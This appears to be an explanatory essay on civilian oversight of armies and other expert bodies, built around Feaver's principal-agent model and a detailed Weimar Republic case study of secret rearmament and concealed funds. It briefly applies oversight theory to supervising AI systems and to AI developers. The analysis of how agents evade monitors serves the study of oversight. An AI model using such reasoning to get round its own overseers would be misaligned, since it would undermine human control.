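# Civilian oversight of organisations with national-security capabilities, from armies to private AI developers

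## What is civilian oversight, and why are expert organisations hard to oversee?

Civilian oversight is the supervision of armed, secret or technically powerful organisations by outsiders who answer to the public. Armies are the oldest case, but nuclear programmes, intelligence services and private companies whose work matters to national defence raise much the same difficulty. A state relies on such an organisation because its members can do something that ordinary officials cannot, and that ability makes the organisation hard to supervise. Most of the theory comes from the study of civil-military relations, a field that took shape in the United States around 1960 and whose scholars still argue over its founding books.

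### Four terms

Civilian control means that elected civilians decide what an armed or security body does, and the body obeys. President Harry Truman exercised it in 1951 when he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who kept publicly disagreeing with American strategy in Korea. Under the historian Richard Kohn's strict definition in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military*, every decision about security, down to the punishment of a sentry who falls asleep on duty, comes from civilians or from officers to whom civilians have delegated it. Kohn concedes that practice falls well short, and calls control "not a fact but a process". Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, cites the political scientist Lindsay Cohn's summary of the conditions scholars set for civilian control. Civilians need the authority and institutions to give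 orders, nobody may unduly influence them while they frame those orders, and the armed forces must obey. The second condition matters because a general who never disobeys can still settle policy by choosing which options the minister sees.

Civilian oversight is narrower than control. Outsiders answerable to the public can see what an organisation does, question it and bring about consequences, but they do not run it. A parliamentary committee exercises oversight when it summons a general to explain a failed weapons purchase, publishes its findings and cuts the next budget. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a similar distinction for the supervision of AI systems. They describe control as operating before or during an action, and oversight as either setting policy or examining what has already happened. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if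 somebody also has control. Likewise, a committee that discovers a dangerous programme in an organisation still needs a minister who can stop it.

An overseer is external when its pay, careers and information do not depend on the body it oversees. An auditor whom parliament appoints and pays is external, while an army inspector who reports to the army's chief is internal. The difference is one of degree, because an auditor who gets all their information from army briefings is external mostly in name. Over years of close contact, overseers can also come to serve the interests of the body they oversee, which political scientists call capture.

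A national-security-relevant technical capability is a technical ability that a state's defence depends on, or that could do harm on the scale of an armed attack. For example, a satellite network that carries an army's orders is such a capability, whoever owns it.

### Strong enough, and obedient enough

In *The Civil-military Problematique*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) gave the basic problem its usual form by asking how a country can have armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask yet subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise. A state can avoid the problem by keeping its army weak, but then it loses its wars. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, traces the worry to Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates wants the city's guardians to be like well-bred dogs, gentle with friends and dangerous to enemies.

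A coup is the most visible failure of civilian oversight and, in settled democracies, the least likely. Among the other failures that Blankshain collects from Feaver, an army may drain society of resources, pull it into wars it does not want, or resist civilian direction to pursue its own interests. Such resistance rarely breaks a law. Kohn, quoted by Blankshain, describes officers who frame the alternatives, tailor their advice, predict nasty consequences, leak to the press, find allies in Congress, or carry out a decision in a way that makes it fail.

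These methods work because the officers know more. Bland (1999), in *Managing the ‘Expert Problem’ in Civil-Military Relations*, identifies two advantages held by senior officers and defence officials. They have a monopoly on technical and operational knowledge, and they have to interpret policy because governments charge them with executing it. *Agency Theory*, an essay on whether Feaver's ideas suit Africa's new democracies, compares the minister to a car owner at the garage. The owner cannot tell what is wrong with the engine, and the mechanic earns more from a more expensive repair. An army that dislikes a mission can likewise exaggerate the threat or the cost. The minister has less choice than the car owner, who can try another garage, because a state usually has only one army.

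Experts should be heard, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide. In a democracy, the public delegates authority to a government, which delegates the use of force to the military but remains answerable to the public for the result. Feaver therefore argues that "civilians have the right to be wrong". Krebs (2021) explains that this principle rests on accountability, because voters can remove a minister much more directly than they can remove a general.

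### Huntington and Janowitz

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) argued that military officers form a full profession, with specialised expertise, a responsibility to society and a corporate identity. Huntington proposed that civilians give this profession autonomy in military matters, and that in return it stay out of politics and stand ready to serve any government that holds legitimate authority. He called this arrangement "objective control" and claimed that it made the army both politically weak and militarily strong. Under it, an officer represents the army's needs to the government, advises on the military implications of different courses of action, and carries out the government's decision even when it runs violently against his military judgement. Few readers today would want to defend Huntington's further claim that American society would have to grow more conservative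 to live safely with the large forces of the Cold War.

The main objection to objective control, made by Kohn, is that the more autonomy an army has, the less civilians control. Objective control may keep generals out of elections but leave them in charge of everything they can label military, and nobody has found a stable line between military and political matters. The historical record also gives Huntington little support. Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* describes wartime leaders, such as Abraham Lincoln and Winston Churchill, who interfered constantly in operations with good results. Blankshain rightly cautions that Cohen picked a handful of successes, which show that civilian interference can help but not that it generally does. Officers who keep out of party politics may also feel loyal to an idea of the state rather than to the elected government, and the army of the Weimar Republic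 is the standard example.

Morris Janowitz, a sociologist, took the opposite view in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought the distinction between war and peace was disappearing and that armies were becoming "constabulary" forces whose every decision had political content. He concluded that officers needed to be politically aware and to share the values of the society they served. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, summarises his fear that an army that grows culturally isolated may develop institutional aims that diverge from the needs of the people it protects.

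Feaver objects that Janowitz's reliance on shared values does not give civilians a method for getting orders carried out. In this respect Janowitz is close to Huntington, because both rely on officers to submit voluntarily. Huntington expects officers to submit because civilians do not interfere in military matters, and Janowitz expects them to submit because they think like other citizens. Neither book gives much guidance on what a minister should do when officers disagree with an order.

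### Feaver's principal-agent account

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) borrows a framework from economics in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as an employee, who usually knows more about it. Feaver treats the civilian government as the principal and the military as the agent, with each acting on what it expects the other to do.

*Agency Theory* sets out Feaver's list of what civilians want from the army. They want it to do what they asked, in the way they asked if they expressed a preference, with full effort and reasonable competence. They also want to preserve a relationship in which civilians make the key decisions in substance as well as in name, and decide which matters to leave to officers. Finally, they want the army to avoid conduct that weakens civilian authority in the long run, even if it gets the immediate job done.

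Feaver assumes that the military has three preferences of its own. Officers value honour, which includes the ethic of subordination. They care about policy, particularly about not risking their lives needlessly and having overwhelming superiority in battle. They also want autonomy. The preference about policy makes the military an unusual agent, because ordinary employees seldom mind which economic policy their employer favours.

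Civilians then choose how closely to monitor the army. Closer monitoring takes more resources, and the more it takes, the less of it they do. The army decides whether to "work" or to "shirk". It shirks if it pursues a goal the government did not set, however diligently, or if it delays, conceals information or leaks it. *About Face* (Swain, 2014) cites an earlier definition by Feaver that also includes incompetence, insolence and any way of carrying out an order that undermines civilians' ability to make later decisions.

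The army's choice depends on whether it expects civilians to find out, and whether it expects them to punish what they find. The second expectation is Feaver's addition, because standard principal-agent models treat punishment as automatic once the principal catches the agent. Feaver thought this was plainly false of generals, some of whom are more popular than the president.

He tested the idea against American history, and Owens reports the results. During the Cold War, civilians and officers wanted quite different things, yet the army mostly worked as civilians directed. Close monitoring was fairly easy, and Truman, an unpopular president, had dismissed MacArthur, a popular hero, which taught a generation of officers to expect punishment for shirking. In the 1990s civilians still monitored closely, but the army shirked. Preferences had moved further apart, and a 1986 act had strengthened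 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, a post held by the popular Colin Powell. President Bill Clinton's awkward relations with the military made punishment unlikely. Owens also writes that there was "practically no civilian oversight" in the Clinton years. This seems to contradict the close monitoring he describes, unless oversight includes punishing shirking as well as watching for it.

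In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) examined when civilians punish military insubordination by comparing MacArthur's case with Powell's successful resistance to Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. They link punishment to how much the issue matters to the civilian and whether the military itself supports the punishment. Two cases, chosen because the insubordination was beyond doubt, can suggest a theory but not confirm it. If the second factor is confirmed, the implication is uncomfortable, because civilians would need the military's consent to discipline it.

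### A simplified condition for obedience

The core of the account fits on one line. What follows is a simplification and not Feaver's own notation:

**The agent obeys when d × p × s ≥ b**

Here *d* is the chance of detection, *p* the chance that a detected breach is punished, *s* the harm the punishment does to the agent, and *b* the agent's gain from disobeying, in the same units as *s*. The left side is the average punishment the agent should expect for disobeying. If that is at least as large as the gain, the agent is on average no better off disobeying.

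If *b* = 10, *s* = 100 and *p* = 0.5, then *d* must be at least 10 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 0.2, so the overseers have to discover at least one breach in five. If they discover two in five, the expected punishment is 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20. This is twice the gain, so the inspection regime appears to deter breaches by a wide margin.

If *p* falls to 0.2, perhaps because a new government is afraid of a popular commander, detection must reach 10 ÷ (0.2 × 100) = 0.5. The same inspectors, with the same access, still succeed at a rate of 0.4, so the expected punishment is only 8 and the agent disobeys.

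| Chance of punishment once detected (*p*) | Detection needed (*d*) | Expected punishment at *d* = 0.4 | Does the agent obey at *d* = 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 8 | No |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 4 | No |
| 0.05 | No level is enough | 2 | No |

The bottom rows matter most for institutional design. With these values of *b* and *s*, even inspectors who saw everything would fail to deter once *p* drops below 0.1. A government that responds to a scandal by hiring more inspectors may therefore achieve little if *p* stays that low.

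The condition assumes that the agent is a single calculating person who knows the odds, whereas an army is many people, and the general who loses his post may not be the one who gained from the breach. This is one reason Kohn wants courts to hold officers personally accountable, with penalties ranging from disgrace and dismissal to prison. The condition also assumes that *p* and *s* are independent, but often nobody dares to impose a very harsh penalty.

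Huntington's and Janowitz's arguments still matter here because they affect the right-hand side of the inequality, *b*, which is what an officer gains by disobeying. Officers gain less if they would feel dishonoured by disobeying or if they share the government's aims. If professional ethics reduced *b* from 10 to 4, the failed regime in the example (*d* = 0.4, *p* = 0.2) would work again, since the left-hand side is 8. Feaver allows for this by counting honour among the things officers want, but his theory doesn't depend entirely on it.

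### When monitoring is worth its cost

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites overwhelming evidence that real firms spend heavily on catching dishonest employees, although the condition implies that a large enough penalty makes most monitoring unnecessary. If *s* rises to 10,000 and *p* stays at 0.5, the overseer needs to catch only one breach in five hundred. The economist Kolm took this logic to its limit in 1973 with the recommendation to "hang tax evaders with probability zero". Since real firms behave so differently, something in the simple theory must be wrong. Two problems may explain why it fails for expert organisations. Punishment is limited, because a state cannot disband its only army or dismiss all of its weapons designers. And as the penalty grows, those who would have to impose it start looking for reasons not to.

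Someone therefore has to monitor the agent and decide how closely. Monitoring is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is greater than the money it takes plus the damage it does to the work. Because obedience in the simplified condition switches at a threshold, extra inspection can change the agent's behaviour completely or not at all. With *p* at 0.5, raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a disobedient agent obey, which may justify almost any amount of spending and disruption. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 has no immediate effect on obedience, but provides a margin against a later fall in *p*, though not always a sufficient one. With *p* at 0.2, raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.2 deters nobody. It still reveals more breaches, which can justify the expense if the overseer can repair the damage afterwards, but when the damage is irreversible, the purpose of monitoring is to deter.

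The damage that oversight can do to the work is harder to measure. The political scientist Risa Brooks, whose research Blankshain summarises, studied the planning for the aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was clearly in charge, but he was in dispute with the army over his plans to transform it. The safeguards he used to secure compliance cut short discussion between civilians and officers and narrowed the range of advice. Owens, who thought Rumsfeld was within his rights, reported at the time that officers believed Rumsfeld wanted yes-men.

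Close supervision can also drive expertise away. *The Bureaucracy*, an MIT lecture by Magazinnik, describes a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which government cannot match private pay, so officials will acquire expertise only if it earns them discretion. The officials who want discretion are the "zealots", who have strong views about policy. The overseer must therefore choose between compliant clerks who know little and experts with an agenda. These types are caricatures, but the dilemma is real, because an overseer who takes away all discretion may end up with an obedient organisation that can no longer do its job.

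Oversight also depends on the overseer's competence. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who miss a failure because they are fallible from those who miss it because they do not understand the system. A second reviewer can back up a fallible one, but adding reviewers does not help if they all lack the same understanding, because they will keep missing the same kind of failure. In a highly technical organisation, money for raising *d* should therefore probably go first to people who understand the work, and only then to more visits.

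### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer can also rely on other people to monitor an organisation. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the American Congress supervises government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending observers into the field and holding hearings, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups monitor agencies, such as access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and they respond when someone reports a problem.

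On this account, legislators prefer alarms to patrols, which take time and mostly turn up matters that no voter cares about. Alarms shift the work of monitoring onto people with a grievance and give politicians a chance to claim credit for solving the problem. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that a Congress that seems to neglect oversight may be doing it with little effort, and that agencies may be quite accountable. The prospect of an alarm can also deter agencies from misconduct.

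Principals can punish shirking severely. Swain recounts the case of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, which took up consumer causes vigorously during the 1970s. The membership of the congressional subcommittee that supervised it then changed, the new members favoured business, and the commission's budget was cut in 1979. The commission was punished for continuing to serve the previous members' preferences, which shows that an agent can become a shirker without changing its behaviour if its principal changes.

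*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a field split between scholars who expected experts to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating meant abdicating, and others who thought oversight was enough to prevent this. Rachel Potter, whom Magazinnik contrasts with McCubbins and Schwartz, objects that agencies, rather than passively accepting the procedures imposed on them, act first and write rules that constrain themselves in ways that suit them.

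Fire alarms have a more basic problem in armed and secret organisations, because they depend on people being able to tell when an agency has harmed them. A farmer notices when an official refuses his subsidy, but nobody outside a weapons laboratory or a signals-intelligence unit notices when its managers skip a safety test. Insiders who notice may be breaking the law if they speak. Whoever raises the alarm may also have a grudge or a commercial interest, and an overseer with no patrols of its own cannot easily check the story. In these organisations, fire alarms therefore yield a low *d* unless somebody protects the insiders who complain, and overseers have to rely more on patrols than they do in ordinary administration.

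### Norms, and their limits

In *Right or Wrong*, Feaver (2025) looks back at his 1996 article and judges that he was "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice". Thirty years of American experience have persuaded him that norms matter more than he had allowed, and he asks future scholars to work on strengthening the norms that build day-to-day trust between civilians and officers. He also sees a strain in the main norm, that civilians have the right to be wrong, because it requires professionals to carry out orders they consider mistaken, and to do so again after the mistake has become obvious.

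This moves him some way back towards Huntington's position, and others had held similar views all along. Kohn wrote in the 1990s that officers' own discipline and restraint ultimately maintain civilian control, whether or not they fear prison. Cohn, in Blankshain's account, invokes the sociologist Max Weber, who ranked selfish gain as the weakest motive for obedience and thought the relationship most stable when people also believe in its legitimacy. None of this refutes the principal-agent account, but an organisation that obeys only when *d* × *p* × *s* is large enough will always need monitoring, and no state has the resources to monitor everything.

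Norms are hard to police, though, partly because people disagree about what they are. In *Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice*, Maurer (2026) distinguishes breaching a norm from breaching the criminal law. He considers both critical threats to civilian supremacy, with different reasons and very different consequences. A general who refuses a lawful order faces a court martial, but one who briefs a friendly journalist against the minister usually goes unpunished. For the most common kinds of shirking, *p* is therefore close to zero, and only the norm restrains officers.

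A deeper objection is that civilian control is necessary for democracy but does not guarantee it. The condition describes obedience to whoever can punish, whether or not the order is lawful or decent. Lawfare's *A Politically Neutral Military Is Not Always Obedient* criticises the literature for largely ignoring the possibility that civilian authorities themselves threaten civil society. In the first months of his second term, President Donald Trump removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and many other senior officers and, by Brooks's account, replaced them with people he considered more loyal to his agenda. In June 2025 he sent Marines and National Guard troops to Los Angeles to support immigration enforcement. Brooks writes that civilians were "most assuredly controlling the military", and she counts this as a warning.

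### Coercion without an army

Brooks argues more broadly that the field has focused on too few organisations. The framers of the American constitution divided authority over the army between president and Congress because armies then held a near-monopoly on large-scale coercion. She argues that they no longer do. In 2021 a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages across much of the eastern United States, and another, on the meat processor JBS, shut plants that produced a fifth of the country's meat. Genetic engineering may put new pathogens within reach of small groups, and tools for AI-generated disinformation are available to anyone. The companies that train the most capable AI models are now among the private organisations with such capabilities.

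Two of Brooks's cases involve Elon Musk. His Starlink satellites carry internet traffic for American warships and army command systems, and he declined to provide the service in Crimea when Ukrainian forces wanted it for an attack on a Russian-controlled target. In early 2025 he led the so-called Department of Government Efficiency, a small team that took over federal payroll, personnel and data systems. Within weeks, and without using force, it had put thousands of officials on leave and frozen billions of dollars in spending.

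She concludes that the American military is no longer "the sole or even primary" coercive threat to democratic institutions. It is easier to accept that the military is not the sole threat than that it is not the primary one. The pipeline and meat-plant attackers wanted ransom and did not try to govern anyone. The efficiency team got its access from an elected president, so it is more an example of civilian authority being misused than of an expert body escaping it. Starlink is a clearer example of a new kind of agent. Its owner holds no commission, has sworn no oath of obedience and faces no court martial, and the government is both his customer and his regulator. A state that depends on a single supplier for the link to its ships will hesitate to punish that supplier, so *p* is low even before any monitoring begins.

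## How did the Weimar Republic lose control of its army?

The Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, lasted from 1919 to 1933. Its armed forces, the Reichswehr, had 100,000 soldiers and 15,000 sailors, the most the Treaty of Versailles allowed after Germany's defeat in the First World War. The republic's founders gave civilians fairly strong legal powers over the Reichswehr. Yet in December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat who had led the first republican government, told parliament that the Reichswehr had become a state within a state with its own policy and laws, according to a press cable in Papers Past's *German Politics*. The phrase "state within a state" is still used, and it describes the army's habits well, but it omits how much ministers helped the army.

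### The controls on paper

The constitution of August 1919 made the president supreme commander. Under its Article 50, as translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Constitution of the German Empire of August 11, 1919* (1919), all presidential orders, including military ones, were invalid until the chancellor or the responsible minister countersigned them and so took responsibility for them. The responsible minister for the army was normally the defence minister. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could summon any minister and force one to resign by formally withdrawing its confidence. It also passed the budget, and a fifth of its members could force it to set up a committee of inquiry. The state could guarantee a loan only if a law authorised it. An Allied commission also inspected Germany until 1927 to check that it had no air force, submarines or other forbidden weapons.

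The armed services could get around each of these controls. Officers chose what the minister saw, and Otto Gessler, who held the post from 1920 to 1928, usually took their side. The countersignature requirement applied only to orders signed by the president, and much of the forbidden work went ahead without such an order. The Reichstag could refuse only the spending it knew about, so the services paid for secret projects with money from outside the budget.

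Allied inspection unintentionally gave the army what was probably its best protection against its own parliament. The army's secret work broke the Treaty of Versailles, so a deputy who exposed it in the Reichstag also exposed it to the French and British governments, and his colleagues could call him a traitor.

### The bargain of 1918 and the putsch of 1920

On 10 November 1918, the day after revolution had toppled the Kaiser, the Social Democratic leader Friedrich Ebert reached an understanding with General Wilhelm Groener of the Supreme Army Command. Groener promised the army's loyalty to the new government. Ebert promised to act against left-wing uprisings, to call a national assembly and to leave military command with the professional officer corps. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *The Military* calls the Social Democrats' reliance on the old command and on the Freikorps, anti-communist volunteer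 units, "a fatal mistake", but points out that the divided workers' movement could not raise an army of its own. Ebert had little choice that winter, with several million soldiers to bring home. The promise about command was the harmful part of the bargain because it outlasted the emergency.

Army officers continued to choose their own successors under the Weimar Republic, with regimental commanders selecting officer candidates as they had under the Kaiser. In 1926, nearly half of the candidates came from officers' families, compared with about a quarter of officers in 1912–13. Paul Löbe, the Reichstag's president, proposed in 1926 recruiting soldiers on physical fitness alone, but the army and the conservatives defeated the proposal.

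The first test of Groener's promise came in March 1920. The government tried to disband two Freikorps brigades, and one of them refused and marched on Berlin, where General Walther von Lüttwitz and a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, proclaimed a new government. Defence Minister Gustav Noske asked his generals to defend the existing government. Only Walther Reinhardt, the head of the army command, agreed. Hans von Seeckt, who ran the disguised general staff, reportedly answered that "Reichswehr will not fire on Reichswehr", and the ministers fled. A general strike ended the putsch within five days. The army was willing to use force against workers, however, and ruthlessly put down an uprising that broke out in the Ruhr during the putsch.

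The consequences of the putsch fell mostly on people who had not taken part in it. Noske lost his ministry, and Reinhardt gave up his command, which went to Seeckt. The government amnestied most of the putschists. Kapp died in custody before his trial, and Lüttwitz eventually drew his pension. Of the leading figures, the courts convicted only Traugott von Jagow, the putsch's interior minister, and sentenced him to five years' confinement. The obedience condition depends on the chance of punishment, and officers learned that this chance was close to zero even for treason.

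### Seeckt's army

Seeckt commanded the Reichswehr from 1920 to 1926 and kept his officers out of party politics, but also at a distance from the republic. *Neue Dokumente zur Geschichte der Reichswehr 1930-1933* (Vogelsang, 1954) recounts that when President Ebert asked in the autumn of 1923 where the Reichswehr stood, the reply from Seeckt was that it stood behind Seeckt himself.

With the country close to breaking up in 1923, Ebert gave Seeckt executive power. Seeckt used it to ban both the Communists and the Nazis and handed it back a few months later, which does not suggest he wanted to be a dictator. But he had also organised a hidden reserve, known as the Black Reichswehr, with Gessler's backing. At its peak it had about 20,000 men, who were officially civilian labourers. On 1 October 1923, some 4,000 of them attempted a putsch at Küstrin, east of Berlin. Seeckt had found the secret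 force hard to control even though he had set it up himself, and he then had it disbanded.

Civilians did eventually remove Seeckt, for a publicly visible offence. A New Zealand newspaper in Papers Past reported that Gessler dismissed him in October 1926 for letting the ex-Kaiser's grandson attend manoeuvres without the minister's consent. By Vogelsang's account, Seeckt's position had already weakened because voters had elected the wartime field marshal Paul von Hindenburg as president in 1925, and no general could have answered Hindenburg as Seeckt had answered Ebert. The army's loyalty had moved from its commander to the head of state, and the cabinet and the Reichstag gained much less from the change.

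### Russia, the Netherlands and the firms

Most of the technology that the treaty prohibited required factories, which are hard to hide. The Reichswehr therefore had the work done abroad, often by private companies, so that neither Allied inspectors nor deputies reading the defence estimates would come across it.

Soviet Russia, also an outcast after the war, had space and wanted German industry. General Otto Hasse went to Moscow for secret talks in February 1923. The Reichswehr ran a flying school at Lipetsk that trained about 120 military pilots and 100 observers, and it tested poison gas near Saratov. A tank school at Kazan trained only about thirty specialists. The aircraft manufacturer Junkers agreed with the Soviet government to build military aircraft in Russia. According to *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (McDonough, 2024), one Moscow plant was to build 100 aeroplanes for German use,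 and German officers travelled to Russia on false passports.

The navy used a submarine design office in the Netherlands, which three German shipyard groups, among them Krupp's Germania yard in Kiel, ran under a Dutch name, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw. The office kept in touch with naval headquarters in Berlin through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz. Its designers could stay in practice by working for foreign customers. A navy outline for a history of its own rearmament, which Allied prosecutors read out at Nuremberg, lists submarine projects and deliveries for Japan, Holland, Turkey, Argentina and Finland (reproduced in PHDN, 1945). In 1926 the navy arranged for a yard in Cadiz, Spain, to build one of the office's designs, a medium-sized boat with torpedo tubes that did not release the telltale air bubble on firing.

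The firms got subsidised work in a trade that the treaty had closed to them at home, and the officers got engineers who kept their skills while the published naval budget contained no submarines. The Reichstag formally kept its full power over the budget, but that power covered less and less of the real programme.

The weakness of this arrangement was that company directors, bankers and dockers were under much less pressure to keep quiet than officers, who faced a court martial and the contempt of their colleagues if they talked. Some of these private partners had also lost money. Much of what the public learned in 1926 and 1927 about secret rearmament came from them.

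### The disclosures of December 1926

On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* printed an article by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt, on munitions shipments from Russia to Germany, and three days later it printed another on the Junkers plant. A memorandum by Junkers seems to have been the source of at least part of the story. *Seeckt's Red Reichswehr*, a left-wing polemic against Moscow and the German Communists, says the memorandum had been available for nine months before the scandal, and mocks the Communist newspaper for refusing to publish it. The Social Democrats also had their own evidence. McDonough writes that dockers in Stettin had seen freighters unloading Russian artillery shells for the Reichswehr and admitted to taking extra pay for their silence.

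On 16 December Scheidemann set out the charges in the Reichstag, where his words were immune from prosecution. The Spectator's *Republicans versus Monarchists in Germany* (1926) lists among them war material and money from Russia, recruits drawn only from anti-republican classes, private subscriptions to the army, and drill for men who were not officially soldiers. Scheidemann accused Gessler of knowingly allowing all of it. The Nationalists called Scheidemann a traitor and walked out. The next day the Reichstag passed a motion of no confidence by 249 to 171, and Chancellor Wilhelm Marx's cabinet resigned.

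The government fell within a fortnight of a newspaper raising the alarm, but the details suggest that parliamentary oversight was weaker than this makes it appear. The German National People's Party, the main party of the nationalist right, voted for the motion because it wanted to join the next government. According to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1926*, the Social Democrats moved it in response to another party leader's speech in favour of a purely bourgeois coalition, and Scheidemann's revelations turned moderate parties as well as the right against them. A hostile newspaper in the University of Halle collection described the whole house, from left to right, as outraged at the Social Democrats. The Auckland Star's *German Political Crisis* (1926) carried a second-hand report that Hindenburg had sternly warned party leaders to leave Gessler alone.

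Marx was back in office by the end of January 1927, with the Nationalists in his cabinet instead of the hoped-for Social Democrats. Gessler remained defence minister. The new government kept quiet about the army's forbidden activities, and the Allied inspectors left Germany that month.

### The Lohmann affair

Captain Walther Lohmann ran the navy's transport division. Early in 1923 his chief, Admiral Paul Behncke, also put him in charge of the navy's "black" funds. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, an intelligence officer's study of captured German files, traces the sources of the nearly $30 million he controlled. At least $25 million came from selling warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. About $2.5 million was the navy's share of emergency money provided when France occupied the Ruhr in 1923. The CIA study says the Reichstag voted for this money, but other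 accounts say the cabinet provided it without parliament's knowledge. Another $2.25 million or so came from smaller sources.

Behncke and Gessler trusted Lohmann and gave him almost complete freedom. His only auditor, whom he chose himself, could check the bookkeeping but had no authority to question what the money was for. His superiors approved most of the projects at the start, but he launched some without telling even the head of the navy. The military projects were mostly sound. Lohmann subsidised the Dutch submarine office and the aircraft makers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach. In 1925 he bought control of a bank, the Berliner Bankverein, to channel the payments.

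By about 1926 the black funds were running down, and Lohmann decided to replenish them by going into business. He backed a company that proposed to raise sunken ships by encasing them in ice and another that tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. His Berliner Bacon Company was meant to take the British bacon market from the Danes, using refrigerator ships that could carry troops in wartime, but it was bankrupt by mid-1927.

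Lohmann's funding of the Phoebus Film Company ruined him. He wanted the company to make patriotic films and to provide cover for naval intelligence in its foreign offices. It had a capital of about $1 million, and between 1924 and 1927 he put more than $2.5 million into it in five grants. His superiors knew about one of these, a state-guaranteed bank loan of March 1926. They signed the guarantee because Lohmann told them that Lignose, a maker of raw film, had also guaranteed the loan and would bear any loss. He did not tell them that he had promised Lignose in writing that it would never have to pay, or that he had given one of its officials a $2,500 "negotiating fee". In early 1927 he arranged two more state-guaranteed loans and signed for the Reich himself. Under the constitution, only a law could authorise such guarantees, but this rule does not seem to have delayed any of them.

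The affair came out because Kurt Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, could not understand how the film company Phoebus was still in business. A former director named Isenburg, who had resigned in disgust, told him about Captain Lohmann, apparently out of spite. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on 8 and 9 August 1927. He thought it was about the navy funding right-wing propaganda, and did not know that Lohmann was also paying for submarines.

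The cabinet responded quickly and rather skilfully. It suspended Lohmann, pressured the *Tageblatt* until Wenkel stopped writing, and asked Friedrich Saemisch, the head of the national audit office, to investigate. Marx spoke privately to the party leaders to secure their silence. When the Reichstag's budget committee demanded Saemisch's report in March 1928, Marx published a substitute that dealt only with the film company's finances, and showed the original to the heads of the opposition parties so they would understand why it had to remain secret. Gessler had resigned in January, just before the debate on the money needed to cover the guarantees. The Communist deputy Ernst Schneller correctly charged that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. But he also alleged that the Western powers were helping Germany prepare a joint attack on the Soviet Union, and the mainstream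 press ignored him.

Lohmann had to retire early on a reduced pension. A court martial would have meant publicity about the treaty. Two journalists who exposed secret military aviation in the weekly *Die Weltbühne* in 1929 were punished more harshly. Carl von Ossietzky, the editor, and Walter Kreiser, who wrote the article, each received an eighteen-month prison sentence in 1931 for betraying military secrets, although much of the story was already known.

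To reform the system, the cabinet set up a Supervisory Commission for the Secret Tasks of the Armed Forces, which had to approve every clandestine project. Its members were the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the audit office. Secret naval money went into a special budget under an officer who could not start projects himself. The CIA study reports no further abuse of secrecy, while illegal spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. It also describes the later programme as considerably larger than Lohmann's, but this is hard to reconcile with its own figures, since Lohmann's $30 million over four and a half years comes to more than $6 million a year. His spending on bacon and films may account for some of the difference.

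The commission was a clearly better internal control than a captain and his hand-picked auditor. But its purpose was to keep future secret projects out of the newspapers, and it had no member from the Reichstag.

### Did the army escape, or did ministers let it?

There is decent evidence that the army and navy escaped civilian control. Seeckt told a president directly that the troops answered to Seeckt himself. Lohmann deceived his superiors about the Lignose guarantee and committed the state's credit on his own signature. He would not have needed to deceive them if ministers had known everything.

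The evidence of complicity is stronger, at least for the later years. Gessler backed the Black Reichswehr in 1923. In his memoirs he wrote that Lohmann's first duty was secrecy, and that if anything went wrong Lohmann was to take the blame in return for a promise to protect his honour, which suggests Gessler expected there to be something to hide. Late in 1926 Seeckt's successor, Wilhelm Heye, who wanted better relations with the government, disclosed the secret programmes to the cabinet, which then cooperated in two large rearmament plans. Civilians alone carried out the cover-up of 1927.

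The navy's outline for its own history, in PHDN, treats the Lohmann case as a turning point. For the years from 1928 until Hitler took power, it lists planned armament work that the government quietly accepted without the legislature's knowledge. This is only a chapter heading, and the prosecutor who read it out did not know whether anyone had written the chapter. But officers drew up the outline under the Nazi regime, when they had reason to boast of rearming in spite of the republic, so their admission that its ministers accepted the work deserves some weight. Hermann Müller, a Social Democrat like Scheidemann, was chancellor from June 1928 to March 1930.

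I therefore think the two readings describe different periods. Until about 1926, ministers knew only part of what was happening and mostly preferred it that way. After that, the cabinet gained more control over secret rearmament, but the Reichstag gained no more oversight. Party leaders who read Saemisch's report and kept quiet contributed to this lack of oversight. The gap was perhaps tolerable until 1930, because the cabinet still depended on the Reichstag and deputies could bring down the people in charge.

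### Schleicher and the presidential cabinets

Groener, the retired general who had made the 1918 bargain, succeeded Gessler, and the ministry never went to a career politician again. In 1929 Groener made Kurt von Schleicher, a staff officer who had served under him in the war, head of a new ministerial office that handled the armed forces' dealings with the cabinet, the parties and the press. An army needs somebody to do that job, but Hindenburg also listened to Schleicher, who was friends with his son from their old regiment, and Schleicher used this access to influence who governed.

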